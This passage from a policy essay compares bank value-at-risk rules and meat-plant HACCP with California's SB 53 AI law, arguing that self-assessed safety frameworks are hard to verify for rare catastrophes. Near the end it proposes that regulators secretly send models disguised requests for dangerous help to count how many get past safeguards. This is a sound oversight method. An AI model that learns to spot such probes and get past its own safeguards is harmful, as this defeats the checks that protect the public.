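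The weakness was in the concept itself. In the example, value-at-risk is $10 million whether the bank lost $12 million or $500 million on each of the five worst days. Backtesting would not distinguish between those two cases either, because it counts how often losses exceed the estimate. A short period of data made the problem worse, because a bank whose data covered only calm markets would get a reassuringly low figure.

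The Committee knew most of this in 1996. It listed the main weaknesses of banks' models, including that extreme price movements are more common than the models assume, that the past is not always a good guide, and that models can't capture exceptional events. It kept the multiplier of three partly to allow for these weaknesses, although many banks complained it was too high. That December, the Basel Committee (1996) reported that banks' own models would generally produce lower capital requirements than the standard method, and considered this appropriate because the models gave banks credit for spreading their risks.

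BIS's *Revised market risk framework* (2017) concludes that weaknesses in the rules had left banks with much too little capital for their trading before the crisis. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, wanted that capital to rise "by several times", according to *Trading book capital must be "several times" higher, FSA says*. The low requirements dated from a time when banks mostly traded securities they could sell quickly, such as government bonds. By 2008, they also held complex credit products that were much harder to sell.

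Turner also criticised value-at-risk for ignoring the worst losses and for making banks' behaviour procyclical, meaning it amplified market swings. The estimates fell in calm markets, which let banks take more risk, but rose together in a crisis, which gave many banks a reason to sell at once.

*The Turner Review* (2009), the regulator's report on the crisis, has a section on "misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". RiskMetrics Group (2009), the company that grew out of J.P. Morgan's method, quotes the review's criticism of models that combine short periods of data with a normal distribution, or bell curve. Under that distribution, a loss five standard deviations worse than average should happen about once in 14,000 years of daily trading, but markets have had several such days in one lifetime.

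The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. At the same 99% level, expected shortfall would be $12 million for the first bank in the example and $500 million for the second. Regulators corrected the borrowed concept, but only after 20 years and a financial crisis that showed how serious its known weaknesses were.

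### HACCP

A method borrowed from the food industry has a better record. The American food company Pillsbury developed Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP, in the 1960s with NASA and the US Army to make safe food for astronauts. A company using HACCP looks for hazards at every stage of production and identifies the points where it can control them. For cooked chicken, one such point is the oven, where the meat might have to reach an internal temperature of 74°C. The company also decides how often to check the temperature, what to do if it is too low, and how to record the result.

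American meat inspectors had traditionally relied on sight and smell, which can't detect bacteria. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP. Plants chose their own limits without needing advance approval, so the duty was quite similar to SB 53's. But inspectors could see a plant's plan and all its records, collect samples, and watch the plant operate.

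Coglianese and Lazer report that the USDA found Salmonella became about 10% to 60% less common after plants adopted HACCP, depending on the type of meat. They also report that illness from seven major kinds of food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed, and the illness figures cover all food.

The plants' plans were much less impressive. When the USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the company's hazard analysis was incomplete. Inspectors were present at every plant but often lacked the expertise to judge a plan. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates seafood, inspected fish processors only once a year. After three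 years, most still had plans that broke its rules.

So contamination fell even though most of the plans officials examined closely were deficient. An incomplete plan may still have made a plant cleaner. The government had also set its own limits for Salmonella and tested meat against them, which may have caused much of the decline. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the Salmonella limits exceeded the department's authority, partly because they measured contamination already on the meat when it arrived at the plant. The evidence supports combining company plans with government testing, but it can't show how well the plans would have worked alone.

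Results from environmental policy also suggest caution. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* concludes that these strategies can help but aren't reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection.

### What separates the cases

Bank supervisors had inspections and daily data, but they didn't have enough experience of the losses that mattered most. Government inspections and measurement of results therefore don't by themselves explain why HACCP did better.

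| | Value-at-risk | HACCP for meat | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common is the harm? | Ruinous losses are rare | Illness is common | Catastrophes are rare |
| What can officials measure? | Daily profits and losses | Bacteria and illness | Mainly incidents that companies report |
| Who collects the data? | Mostly the bank | Government, as well as the company | Mostly the developer |
| Can officials inspect? | Yes | Yes, continuously | The act gives no express right |
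| What does the company gain from a low estimate of risk? | It needs less capital | It needs fewer controls | It can release sooner, with fewer safeguards |
| What if the company's method is wrong? | Capital of three times the estimate | Government limits on Salmonella | No separate limit |

SB 53 has more in common with value-at-risk on most of these points. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the frameworks work, just as a calm year was weak evidence that a bank was safe. Developers also gain from a reassuring result. And if all the leading developers use similar thresholds, one mistake could affect them all, much as banks with similar models got into trouble at the same time.

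Other AI laws have more of the missing protections. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin, and officials receive samples from a model's tests. Illinois will have independent auditors from 2028, but they will mainly check whether a developer followed its own framework. Similarly, the USDA's inspectors could often tell whether a plant was following its plan but not whether the plan was good.

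Regulators can't test for a catastrophe the way the USDA tests for Salmonella, but they could measure the safeguards meant to prevent one. Braithwaite describes a manager at a drug company who suspected that laboratory staff were recording weak batches as full strength. The manager secretly slipped weak samples into their work to see whether they would notice. Officials could do something similar by sending a developer's model 1,000 disguised requests for dangerous help every few months and counting how many got past the safeguards. If the number rose from 5 to 40, they would know that the safeguards had weakened, whatever the developer had promised in its framework. Braithwaite notes that government inspectors had no legal authority to test a drug factory this way, and SB 53 doesn't expressly give California's officials that authority over AI developers.

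Regulators could use HACCP's approach more directly for some of the harms that SB 53 leaves out. Fraud and wrong medical advice are common enough to count, so officials could compare how often they occur before and after a new rule. SB 53 concentrates on rare disasters, where regulators have the fewest results to learn from and a mistake in the developers' concepts could stay hidden the longest.
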